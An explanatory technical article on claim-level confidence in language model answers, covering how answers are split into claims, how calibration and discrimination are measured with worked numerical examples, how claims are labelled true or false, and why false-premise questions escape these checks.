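# Claim-level confidence in language model answers: decomposition, calibration and failure on false-premise questions

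## What claim-level confidence is and how it is measured

Language models write fluent text whether or not it is true, and a long answer usually mixes true and false statements. Claim-level confidence is a separate estimate, for each factual statement in an answer, of the probability that the statement is correct.

Suppose a model answers a question about the Danube with four sentences: "The Danube rises in Germany. It passes through Vienna. It is the longest river in Europe. It empties into the Black Sea." The third sentence is wrong, because the Volga is longer, and the other three are right.

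Suppose also that the whole answer comes with a confidence of 0.75. This matches the share of its sentences that are true, three out of four, but it doesn't show the reader which sentence to check, so they still have to check all four. The score is also ambiguous. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, point out that a single score for a long answer can mean a 75% chance that everything in it is right, or certainty that 75% of it is right. Separate scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 for the four sentences have the same average, but they show the reader that the sentence to check first is the one about Europe's longest river.

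A score for the whole answer can also make a model look better calibrated than it is, because overconfidence in some statements cancels out underconfidence in others. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested seven models and found that the error was generally larger for single statements than for whole answers. In one test, Mistral-7B wrote short biographies. The experimenters then showed it each statement in context, asked about it, and took the probability the model gave to the word "True" as its confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8.3 percentage points for whole biographies and 24.8 for single statements.

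*Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared confidence in whole answers with confidence in the facts inside them. Confidence varied widely between facts in the same answer, and the distribution of whole-answer scores looked much like the distribution of the highest fact score in each answer. One high-confidence fact seems to raise the score of the whole answer. Both studies used older models, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current ones, but the cancelling is arithmetic and does not depend on the model.

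### Terms and steps

A **claim** is a single factual statement taken from an answer. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, ask that a claim assert one thing, that evidence could support or contradict it, and that it make sense without the rest of the answer. "It is the longest river in Europe" fails the last test until someone replaces "it" with "the Danube". *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) represents an answer as a set of claims $c_1,\dots,c_N$, each with a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and a label $z_i$, which is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if not.

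The **raw score** of a claim is the number it gets before any correction on labelled data. **Calibration** is agreement between the stated confidence and the share of claims that turn out correct at that confidence. Perfect calibration means

$$P(z = 1 \mid p = \beta) = \beta \quad \text{for every } \beta \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

so that out of 100 claims at 0.8, about 80 are true. **Discrimination** is how well the scores rank correct claims above incorrect ones, whatever their numerical values. A **post-hoc calibrator** is a function, fitted on labelled examples, that turns raw scores into probabilities and leaves the model itself unchanged; temperature scaling and isotonic regression are common choices.

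First, a program (usually another language model) decomposes the answer into claims. Each claim then gets a raw score, for instance by asking a model how sure it is of the claim or counting how many other sampled answers to the same question support it. People or automatic fact-checkers label claims from answers to a separate set of questions as correct or incorrect, and an analyst fits the calibrator to these labels and the claims' scores. New answers then go through the same splitter, scorer and calibrator, and the user applies a rule to each claim's resulting probability to decide whether to keep the claim, check it against a source, or drop it. Whether the question itself made sense needs a separate check.

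### The reliability diagram and ECE

The measures below are all explained with the same example, in which a model has produced 20 claims. Ten have a score of 0.9, and 7 of those are correct. The other ten have a score of 0.6, and 6 of those are correct. So 13 of the 20 claims are correct, a base rate of 0.65.

A reliability diagram shows calibration by plotting confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct claims on the vertical axis. The analyst groups claims of similar confidence into bins and draws one bar per bin. If the scorer is perfectly calibrated, the tops of the bars lie along the diagonal. A bar below the diagonal means overconfidence, and one above it means underconfidence. In the example, the bar at 0.6 reaches exactly 0.6, while the bar at 0.9 reaches only 0.7. The plain diagram does not show how many items are in each bin, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) mention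 in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, so a large gap may be based on only three claims. Abbasli and colleagues therefore print on each bar the percentage of points it contains.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between bar and diagonal, with each bin weighted by the share of claims in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

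Here $n$ is the number of claims, $B_m$ is the set of claims in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of them that are correct and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their mean confidence. With ten bins of equal width the two groups fall into different bins, and

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\tfrac{10}{20}\,|0.7-0.9|+\tfrac{10}{20}\,|0.6-0.6|=0.10.$$

The absolute value discards the direction of the error, so an ECE of 0.10 may come from an overconfident scorer or an underconfident one. Telling them apart requires the diagram.

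### What binning does, and what smooth ECE changes

Binning is convenient, but it distorts the result. If 8 of the ten claims at 0.6 in the example were correct, the scores would be 0.2 too low in that group and 0.2 too high in the other. Ten bins would give an ECE of 0.20. Two bins split at 0.5 would put all 20 claims in the same bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so ECE would be zero even though every score is off by 0.2.

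Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that this happens in one direction only: averaging within bins can lower the true calibration error and can never raise it. They also showed the effect in practice. For an image classifier whose scores they had already corrected, 15 bins suggested a calibration error of around 0.02, while finer bins put it at least twice as high. (Their main measure squares the gaps, but they report the same pattern for ECE.)

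Very narrow bins make expected calibration error (ECE) unreliable when few claims are labeled. A bin with a single claim has an accuracy of 0 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.7 differs from the bin's accuracy by 0.3 or 0.7. An ECE value is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins and the number of claims.

ECE can also change sharply when confidence scores barely change. If ten claims all have confidence 0.5 and five are correct, ECE is zero. If the correct claims move to 0.501 and the incorrect ones to 0.499, no reader would notice the difference, but the two groups now fall on opposite sides of a bin edge and ECE rises to 0.499. Removing the bins does not help, because the unbinned quantity has the same discontinuity.

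Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a sliding average. At each point $t$ on the confidence scale, smooth ECE takes the differences $z_i-p_i$ between label and score, weights each by how close $p_i$ lies to $t$, and lets positive and negative differences among neighbours cancel. It then adds up the size of what is left over the whole scale:

$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma=\int_0^1\Bigl|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_\sigma(t,p_i)\,(z_i-p_i)\Bigr|\,dt$$

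The weight $K_\sigma$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma$, reflected at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside that interval. The smooth ECE is the value of $\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma$ at the width where it equals $\sigma$. Exactly one such width exists because the integral never increases as $\sigma$ grows, so the analyst does not choose it.

The absolute value must be taken outside the sum so that positive and negative differences between score and label can cancel. Abbasli and colleagues print it inside, which gives the mean distance between score and label, and that is large even for a well-calibrated scorer. This is presumably a misprint, because the values they report are far too small to have come from that formula.

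Smooth ECE is 0.10 on the original 20 claims, the same as the binned figure, because the differences in the 0.6 group sum to zero and so cannot offset the other group's overconfidence. When the two groups err in opposite directions, smooth ECE is about 0.14, compared with the exact value of 0.20 and the zero given by two wide bins. For the ten claims just either side of 0.5, smooth ECE is about 0.02, whereas ECE was 0.499.

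It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) introduced a different smoothed version of ECE and found in preliminary experiments on image classifiers that ordinary binned ECE stayed close to it. Błasiok and Nakkiran accept that one bin per value is reasonable when a forecaster uses only a few fixed probabilities. Claim scores often take only a few values. A model that states its confidence in set phrases such as "high" or "medium" produces only a handful, and a count over ten sampled answers has only eleven possible values. Smoothing is more useful when scores vary continuously, as do those based on the probabilities a model assigns to words.

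### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and label:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-z_i)^2$$

In the group at 0.9, seven correct claims contribute $0.1^2$ each and three incorrect ones contribute $0.9^2$ each, for a total of 2.50. The group at 0.6 contributes $6\times0.4^2+4\times0.6^2=2.40$. Dividing the combined total of 4.90 by the 20 claims gives a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.245.

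Kumar and colleagues note that the Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a "sharpness" term, which depends on how well the scores separate the claims into groups with different accuracies. Here the squared calibration error is $\tfrac12\times0.2^2=0.02$, and the remaining 0.225 of the score is the uncertainty left inside the two groups. A better Brier score can therefore come from better calibration, better separation, or both, and the score alone does not show which.

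### AUROC and AURC

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,z_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,z_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i>p_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[p_i=p_j]\Bigr)$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect claims. The example has 13 correct claims and 7 incorrect ones, so 91 pairs. In 28 pairs the correct claim has 0.9 and the incorrect one 0.6. In 18 pairs it is the other way round, and 45 are ties. AUROC is $(28+22.5)/91\approx0.555$, barely better than the 0.5 of a coin toss.

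AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is closer to what a user does with the scores. Sort the claims from most to least confident and accept them in that order. Coverage is the share accepted so far, and selective risk is the error rate among the accepted. AURC averages that risk over all levels of coverage:

$$\mathrm{AURC}=\int_0^1 R(\varphi)\,d\varphi\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}R_k$$

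where $R(\varphi)$ is the risk at coverage $\varphi$ and $R_k$ the error rate among the $k$ most confident claims. Lower is better. The baseline, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) explains in work on identifying molecules, is a random order, which gives the overall error rate at every coverage. For the 20 claims that is 0.35.

When claims have tied scores, AURC can depend on the order in which they are accepted. The example has only two distinct scores, so the data do not determine which of the ten claims at 0.9 comes first. If a program accepts tied claims in file order, AURC is 0.159 when the correct claims in each group come first and 0.523 when the incorrect ones do. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found this fault in an existing implementation and corrected it by letting the curve step only where the score changes. Averaging over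 all possible orders of the tied claims also fixes the problem and gives 0.317 here.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection to AURC, that it puts excessive weight on errors at high confidence. An error in the most confident claim counts towards the risk at every level of coverage, and at low coverage there are few correct claims to dilute it. With 20 claims, such an error adds 0.18 to AURC, while an error in the least confident claim adds 0.0025, a ratio of 72 to 1. Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the total number of claims, which reduces the ratio to 20 to 1. In their tests, this changed the ranking of methods on five of six data sets. Users who are most worried about confident errors may not mind the heavier weighting. AURC also falls whenever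 the model makes fewer mistakes, even if it ranks its claims poorly, so it is a bad way to compare the confidence scores of two models with different accuracy.

### Two different goals

Changing every 0.9 in the overconfident group to 0.7 reduces ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.225. The scores are now calibrated, but they are no better at picking out the false claims. AUROC stays at 0.555 and AURC is also unchanged, because 0.7 is still above 0.6 and the ranking of the claims has not changed.

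| Scores for the 20 claims | ECE | Brier | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 | 0.317 |
| Corrected: 0.7 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 | 0.317 |
| 0.65 for every claim | 0 | 0.228 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 for each correct claim, 0.4 for each incorrect one | 0.40 | 0.160 | 1 | 0.079 |

The third row is the extreme case, a scorer that gives every claim the base rate of 0.65. It is perfectly calibrated, since 65% of the claims are correct, but it gives a reader no help in deciding which claims to check. Its Brier score is still better than that of the raw scores, which carry a little information about individual claims but lose more through overconfidence than they gain from that information. After the correction, the two-valued scores have a slightly better Brier score than the constant scorer, 0.225 compared with 0.2275.

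The scores in the last row separate true claims from false ones perfectly, but their ECE is high, at 0.40. Poor calibration of this kind is much easier to correct than poor discrimination, because a calibrator fitted on labelled claims would map 0.6 to 1 and 0.4 to 0. In the third row every claim has the same score, so no function of the score alone can separate true claims from false ones, and better discrimination requires a better raw score.

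The same split appears in real data. On a set of trivia questions, Abbasli and colleagues applied Platt scaling, a two-parameter calibrator, to the scores of the model Llama-3.1-8B. ECE fell from 0.046 to 0.013 and AURC stayed at 0.523. The method with the best AURC in that comparison, 0.400, had an ECE of 0.242. (Their AUROC for Platt scaling slips from 0.532 to 0.495, which a rescaling that keeps the order cannot cause, so those two figures need some caution.)

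The zero in the second row of the table overstates how well the correction works, because the same 20 claims were used both to set the new value of 0.7 and to test it. Ten claims are far too few to estimate a probability reliably. If the true rate of correct claims at that score were 0.5 or 0.85, exactly seven out of ten would still be correct about one time in eight. Calibrators therefore need many labelled claims, and their ECE is meaningful only on claims that were not used to fit them.

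### False-premise questions

None of these measures tests whether the question itself rests on a false assumption. A presupposition, or premise, is something that a question assumes without asserting it. A false-premise question has at least one false presupposition, so a direct answer misleads. For example, "Why is the Danube longer than every other river in Europe?" wrongly presupposes that the Danube is Europe's longest river. Such questions are a hard case because a model may accept the premise and state false claims with high confidence, as Abbasli and colleagues observed on questions built around common misconceptions. An answer can also mislead when all its claims are true, for instance by listing correct facts about the Danube's length and tributaries and leaving the reader believing that no river in Europe is longer.

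## Splitting an answer into claims

In the first step, decomposition, a program called the extractor splits the answer into claims. Only these claims get probabilities, so no later step can make up for a statement the extractor misses.

### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose a user asks how useful the Danube is for shipping, and a model replies:

> The Danube rises in the Black Forest and empties into the Black Sea. It passes through four capitals, and its riverfront in Budapest is the loveliest in Europe. A canal that opened in 1992 connects it to the Main, a tributary of the Rhine. In dry summers, low water forces barges to carry lighter loads. They plan to deepen the worst stretch next year. Since the canal opened in 1992, barges have been able to travel from the Black Sea to the North Sea.

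The extractor first splits the text into sentences, six in this example. It gives each sentence to a language model, together with the question and some neighbouring sentences, because a sentence may be unclear on its own. The fourth, for instance, refers to low water without naming the river.

The model then removes anything that can't be checked. The second sentence keeps only its first half, because it is an opinion that Budapest's riverfront is the loveliest in Europe. The model also removes advice, speculation and vague introductions. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) introduced the extractor Claimify in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. In one of their examples, Claimify dropped "mind blowing" from a sentence about a neutron star's speeds and kept the figure of up to 600 rotations per second.

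The next step is to replace pronouns, so "it" becomes "the Danube". The fifth sentence is harder because neither the question nor the answer shows who "they" are or which year "next year" is. Claimify keeps an ambiguous sentence only if a group of readers would probably agree on what it means, so it would drop this one.

Finally the extractor splits what is left and merges repeats. The sixth sentence repeats the canal's opening date, which needs only one claim. Eight claims remain:

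1. The Danube rises in the Black Forest.
2. The Danube empties into the Black Sea.
3. The Danube passes through four capitals.
4. A canal connects the Danube to the Main.
5. The canal between the Danube and the Main opened in 1992.
6. The Main is a tributary of the Rhine.
7. In dry summers, low water on the Danube forces barges to carry lighter loads.
8. The canal between the Danube and the Main lets barges travel from the Black Sea to the North Sea.

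If the repeated date stayed in the list, one wrong year would count as two errors in every accuracy and calibration figure. An extractor that handles one sentence at a time can't detect the repeat, so merging duplicates requires another pass over the whole list. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reduces the problem by splitting the whole text at once. It then matches each claim to the words it came from, which would let a program highlight the doubtful words in the original answer.

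### From FActScore to later extractors

Most current extractors derive from FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023 to measure how much of a generated biography Wikipedia supports. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) describes its procedure. A program splits the biography into sentences, and a language model breaks each sentence into "independent facts", guided by worked examples in the prompt. The FActScore is the percentage of those facts that the reference text supports.

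This leaves two gaps. FActScore has no separate step to make each claim understandable on its own, and it treats everything in the text as checkable. Both gaps are less visible in biographies, where nearly every sentence states a fact about the same person. SAFE, a 2024 successor, added a second prompt that rewrites each claim so that it stands alone. VERISCORE (2024) addressed the second gap by extracting only verifiable claims, which it defines as descriptions of a single event or state, with whatever details of time, place or identity the reader needs.

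Rewriting a claim to stand alone can introduce errors. Gunjal and Durrett's "molecular facts" method (2024) adds context where a name could refer to several people. Metropolitansky and Larson object that this method makes the model choose a person even when the text doesn't show which one is meant, and that the model chooses from memory, which may be wrong. Claimify allows the model to leave the person unspecified. It also puts inferred words in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so readers can see what came from the context.

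Prompts from 2026 contain many of the same rules. The *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) prompt requires the extractor to preserve dates, quantities, negation and time scope, and forbids it to add facts. *CREDENCE* (2026) also requires that every entity in the sentence appear in some claim and that no two claims be near-paraphrases. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) adds a step that identifies relationships between facts before splitting them. That step matters for claim 8 above, "Barges can travel from the Black Sea to the North Sea", which is true but omits the canal's role, the main point of the original sentence.

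It is hard to tell which of these rules affect the claims produced. Wanner and colleagues found that two prompts with different instructions but the same worked examples produced almost identical numbers of claims, while new examples produced about a third more. *CREDENCE* reports that earlier systems had used a different prompt for each model, and that this alone created a gap of up to 0.14 in its measure of how well the claims match the source. A comparison of extractors that changes both the model and the prompt therefore can't separate their effects.

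### How small a claim should be

A sentence is easy to extract and keeps its context, but it often mixes several facts. If the canal sentence gave the date as 1982, a single low score would also cast doubt on what it says about the canal, the Main and the Rhine. Scoring each fact as a separate claim would show where the error is. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues also found that scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences.

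Splitting has no natural end. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which divides into one claim per state, and show that further splitting leads to "California exists". Such claims are true but useless, and they raise the model's score. For example, only the date is wrong in the sentence "A canal that opened in 1982 connects the Danube to the Main". The sentence scores 0% as a single claim and 50% when split into the date and the connection. If the extractor also adds "The Danube is a river" and "The Main is a river", the score rises to 75%.

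*EvoTrustRAG* splits a conjunction when its parts could receive different support labels. The date and the connection would then be separate claims. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) calls for facts that are "granular but not oversegmented" and keeps a list together when the same statement applies to every item. Under that rule, "The Danube passes through Vienna, Bratislava, Budapest and Belgrade" is one claim, and one wrong city makes the whole claim false. *EvoTrustRAG*'s rule seems better for confidence scores because the reader wants to know which city is wrong.

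Fixed formats cause a different problem. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) compared splitting into as many facts as a claim contains with forcing it into six slots (who, what, when, where, why and how). Short claims don't have enough content for six slots, so the fixed format produced fragments too vague to check, while the flexible split did not. A length limit can also remove context. The extractor that Abbasli and colleagues used allows at most 15 words per claim, and claim 8 has 19. (It produced three to five claims per answer on average for trivia questions, and four to six for questions about misconceptions.)

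Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*, compared units from whole documents down to parts of sentences and found that smaller units did not always improve fact-checking. They used older models to check summaries against a source document, so their result is more useful as a warning against assuming that smaller is better than as a guide to the right size.

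### The same text, different factuality scores

The extraction method also changes how accurate a model appears to be. Wanner and colleagues took biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models and split the same texts into claims in several ways. Depending on the method, the average FActScore ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%, and the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5.

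Most of that range comes from one method, which built claims from a grammatical parse and produced statements such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The prompted extractors averaged between 33.0% and 35.3%. The extractor with the fewest claims and the one with the most both averaged 33.0%, so doubling the number of claims did not by itself change the score. Splitting produces more easy true claims, as in the canal example, but it can also turn one wrong statement into several wrong claims. These two effects seem to have cancelled out here.

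The average can stay stable while results for particular models change. Reducing the fixed examples in the FActScore prompt from seven to one left the average at 35.3% but reversed the order of two versions of Vicuna. The parser-based method also ranked ChatGPT above GPT-4, whereas every prompted method ranked GPT-4 first.

Rewriting claims can change their factuality score even when their number stays the same. *DnDScore* (2024) split biographies into claims, then added the missing context to each one, which raised the FActScore by almost 13%. A calibrator fitted on one extractor's claims may therefore give the wrong probabilities for another's, because the share of correct claims at a given raw score can change.

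### Extraction errors and their effect on probabilities

Metropolitansky and Larson compared four extractors on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. They used GPT-4o to run the extractors and to judge the results. One of the extractors, DnD, splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt. The percentages below follow from their results.

| Extractor | Claims that do not follow from the answer | Checkable details missed | Uncheckable details included |
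|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 1.0% | 12.4% | 11.2% |
| VeriScore | 0.8% | 43.9% | 3.1% |
| SAFE | 3.4% | 12.6% | 73.8% |
| DnD | 10.9% | 7.8% | 80.5% |

No extractor is best in every column. VeriScore almost never invents a claim, but it misses nearly half of the checkable details. DnD misses the fewest details but includes most of the opinions. Claimify has the best balance, though its own developers ran the test. The small differences in the first column are uncertain, because GPT-4o's judgements conflicted with the researchers' labels on 5 of 80 claims.

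Omissions are the most dangerous of these errors for a reader, because a statement the extractor missed has no score and can look as if it passed the check. ECE and the other measures can't detect omissions, since they average only over the claims the extractor found. An interface should therefore show which parts of the answer have no score.

An invented claim is useless even if its probability is accurate, because it isn't in the answer. Wanner and colleagues recommend checking every claim against its source sentence and discarding those that the sentence doesn't support. In their data this usually raised the FActScore, which suggests that the reference text tended not to support the invented claims either. Opinions that remain cause problems during labelling. A fact-checker who finds no evidence for "Budapest has the loveliest riverfront in Europe" may label it false, and the calibrator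 is then trained on a meaningless label.

A claim that combines two facts gets only one probability. Suppose an answer states that a canal exists and opened on a certain date, with a probability of 0.95 for its existence and 0.6 for the date. The combined claim can't be more probable than 0.6, and a reader who sees only the combined probability has reason to doubt that the canal exists.

Dropping a qualifier or changing the tense can make a true statement false. Without "in dry summers", claim 7 implies that barges on the Danube always have to carry lighter loads. *Mastering the ABCDs of Complex Questions* (Balepur, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which GPT-3.5 turned a question about the past into the claim "Vienna has one bishop named Melchior Klesl" and then judged it false. The model judged the claim true when "has" was replaced with "had".

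How to treat hedges is less clear-cut. The *EvoTrustRAG* prompt generally omits hedges and citations. It is defensible to drop "probably" if a calibrated probability will replace it, but not to drop "according to one historian", because that changes what would make the claim true. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, treats a source attribution as a claim that needs checking.

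Missing context is harder to measure, because a claim may look complete when it isn't. One of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples is "John Smith supports government regulations", which makes sense on its own. But the original sentence concerned a podcast about electric vehicles, and Smith may oppose regulation in other areas. The researchers point out that the gap shows only once someone fact-checks the claim. They therefore added all the available context to each claim and tested whether an automatic fact-check gave a different verdict. The verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extractor and the search engine. Some of those changes may reflect different search results more than missing context.

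Abbasli and colleagues put the total for all extraction errors at 8 to 12% of claims, based on 50 examples. (They print it as "<8-12%", which could mean a range or an upper limit.) The sample is small, so if the examples were single claims and five were faulty, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. They don't break the figure down by type of error.

If even 10% of extracted claims misrepresented the answer, extraction errors would be as common as false claims among claims with a calibrated score of 0.9. As few as 80% of those claims could then be both true and faithful to the answer. Calibration doesn't remove extraction errors, because the labels apply to the claims as extracted.

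### Reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer, and an extractor given all of it will turn this reasoning into claims. A trace might contain "Perhaps the Volga flows into the Black Sea. No, it flows into the Caspian." The first sentence can become a false claim even though the model rejected it and it does not appear in the answer.

Abbasli and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's traces produced many claims about intermediate steps, with poorly calibrated confidence, and that these outweighed the claims in the answer when the scores were averaged. For example, one final claim at 0.95 and nine intermediate claims at 0.6 have a mean of 0.635, which is a poor measure of confidence in the answer. The researchers recommend extracting claims only from the final answer and report a consistent improvement from doing so, but they give no figures. *AgenticFinBench*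 has the same restriction in its prompt and also excludes descriptions of the agent's own process.

The main reason for this rule is that people act on the final answer, so its claims are the ones that need probabilities. A mistake in the working matters when it reaches the answer, where the extractor can pick it up.

Sometimes the final answer is a single word or number, which isn't a claim. In these cases, prompts such as the one in *TriQua* (2026) let the extractor use the question to write a full sentence.

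### The presupposition that no claim contains

When an extractor uses the question's wording to turn a short answer into a full sentence, it can copy a false premise into the claim. If a user asks when the canal between the Danube and the Volga opened and the model replies "1952", the extractor may write "The canal between the Danube and the Volga opened in 1952". No such canal exists, but the claim appears to be only about a date.

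Splitting a claim further can help in such cases. Balepur and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the claim that a character in the novel *The Shipping News* reveals his sheltered life by making a certain remark, and the model accepted it. When they asked separately whether the character makes the remark, the model correctly judged that he does not.

That only works if the claim contains the premise. Suppose a user asks, "Why did the 1992 canal make the Danube Europe's busiest inland waterway?" The model replies, "The canal connects the Danube to the Main. Barges can therefore carry cargo between the Black Sea and the North Sea without unloading it on the way." Both sentences are true, and every claim taken from them deserves a high probability. But Europe's busiest inland waterway is the Rhine. The answer offers these facts as an explanation, so it relies on the false premise without stating it.

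Even a perfect extractor would miss the false premise that the Danube is the busiest waterway, because claims have to follow from the answer and nothing in these two sentences implies it. *EvoTrustRAG* forbids facts that are absent from the answer, and *TriQua* tells the extractor not to decompose the question. Relaxing those rules would let in more invented claims, so the search for false premises has to start from the question.

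## Labelling claims as true or false

A calibrator learns from labelled claims how often claims with a given raw score are labelled "correct". Its output is therefore the probability that a claim would receive that label, which equals the probability that the claim is true only if the labels are right.

If the labellers checked claims against Wikipedia, a calibrated confidence of 0.8 means that Wikipedia supports about 80% of the claims given that score. True claims too obscure for Wikipedia count as errors.

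### Comparison with a fixed article

In the simplest procedure, a labeller checks whether a single source supports the claim. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applied this procedure to model-written biographies of 183 people with English Wikipedia pages. Freelancers marked each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the request. For a tenth of the data, two people labelled each claim, and they agreed 88% to 96% of the time, depending on which model had written the text.

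Human labelling cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. A program retrieves passages from Wikipedia and puts them in a language model's prompt with the claim and the words "True or False?". The best variants came within two percentage points of the human FActScore, but that score is an average, so errors in opposite directions cancel. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller model did, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, so its average was often further off. A calibrator learns from individual labels, so the labeller with the most accurate average isn't necessarily the best one for training it.

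### Searching the web

SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) checks claims against web search results instead of a fixed article. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a language model writes search queries for each claim, reasons through the results in several steps, and labels the claim supported, irrelevant or unsupported.

Its successors keep this design but try to search less or read more. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), a system called FaStFact reads longer chunks of documents instead of search snippets, and labels some claims using the model's own confidence before any search. Similarly, the prompt in *EAVer* (2026) calls for a search only when a group of related claims includes one with medium or low confidence. This saves money, but the model then labels the confident claims from memory, so the labels are a poor test of whether those claims are true.

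The source used to check claims has a large effect on their labels. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) labelled the same biography claims from Llama-3.1-8B twice with the same verifier. Web results supported 35.1% of the claims in an average biography, while the person's Wikipedia article supported 14.0%. Nearly all the claims supported by Wikipedia were also supported by the web, so most of the gap must come from facts that Wikipedia lacks or that retrieval missed. Calibrators fitted to the two sets of labels would give very different probabilities to the same claims.

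### Human review

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had three professional annotators label each of 1,913 claims from language model answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. The annotators used up to ten web pages per claim and recorded the passage that supported each judgement. The pages came from a list of 1,397 approved domains, including those of government bodies, universities and newspapers. The list left out two fact-checking sites, whose articles might have revealed the verdict.

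Each label applies to a stated date, because a claim such as "Low water is delaying barges on the Danube" can be true in August and false in October.

Labelling cost about $7.50 per claim, so 1,000 labelled claims for a calibrator would cost about $7,500. Two more annotators relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. The two annotators already had the passage used for the original judgement, so this tested how people read evidence but not how well they find it.

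### Contradicted or not supported

FActScore labels a claim "not supported" whether the reference text contradicts it or doesn't mention it. For example, an article that says the Danube rises in the Black Forest contradicts the claim that it rises in the Alps. If the same article has nothing on barge traffic, a claim about barge delays gets the same label but may still be true. Min and colleagues examined 30 "not supported" claims from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search, and found that a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted only 13 of them. Seven were missing from pages where one would expect to find them, five were opinions, three were labelling mistakes, one was irrelevant, and one involved an inconsistency within Wikipedia.

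Automatic labellers need an explicit rule for distinguishing refuted claims from claims that lack evidence. The prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) allows the label "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim, because without that rule a model tends to treat missing evidence as refutation. Labellers also need a rule for claims with several parts. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) labels a claim supported only if there is evidence for all of it, and refuted if any part is contradicted.

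How the analyst treats undecided claims can change measured accuracy more than improving the model does. Niwa and colleagues had 1,738 claims that were definite enough to check. The evidence supported 929 of them, refuted 250 and left 559 undecided. Accuracy is 79% if the undecided claims are excluded, 53% if they all count as wrong and 86% if they all count as true.

If undecided claims count as wrong, a calibrated confidence score is the probability that the source supports the claim, which suits a user who acts only on documented facts. If they are left out, the score is the probability that a claim is true given that the source settles it. That probability is probably too high for obscure claims, which more often lack evidence and which models also seem to get wrong more often. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became rarer, although less detailed Wikipedia articles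 may explain part of that drop.

Another option is to remove the undecided label. *MUCH* (2025) did this because the labelling model rarely used its neutral label and most disagreements between annotators involved that label. But labellers then have to guess when they are undecided, and users of the data can no longer tell which labels were guesses.

### Two audits of automatic labels

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, show how much a manual check can change. To compare several confidence signals, they put 100 TriviaQA questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. A program marked an answer correct if it matched one of the accepted answers, ignoring small differences in formatting. Accuracy was 0.86 for DeepSeek and 0.88 for Sonnet.

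The researchers then read every answer that the program had marked wrong. Four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. In one case the program had failed to match "Hazell" with "James Hazell", and in another the reference answer wrongly gave the tennis player Jimmy Connors ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight. The researchers also removed a disputed question about the origin of French fries, which had counted as an error for both models. After these changes, DeepSeek had 90 correct answers out of 99 (0.909) and Sonnet had 91 (0.919).

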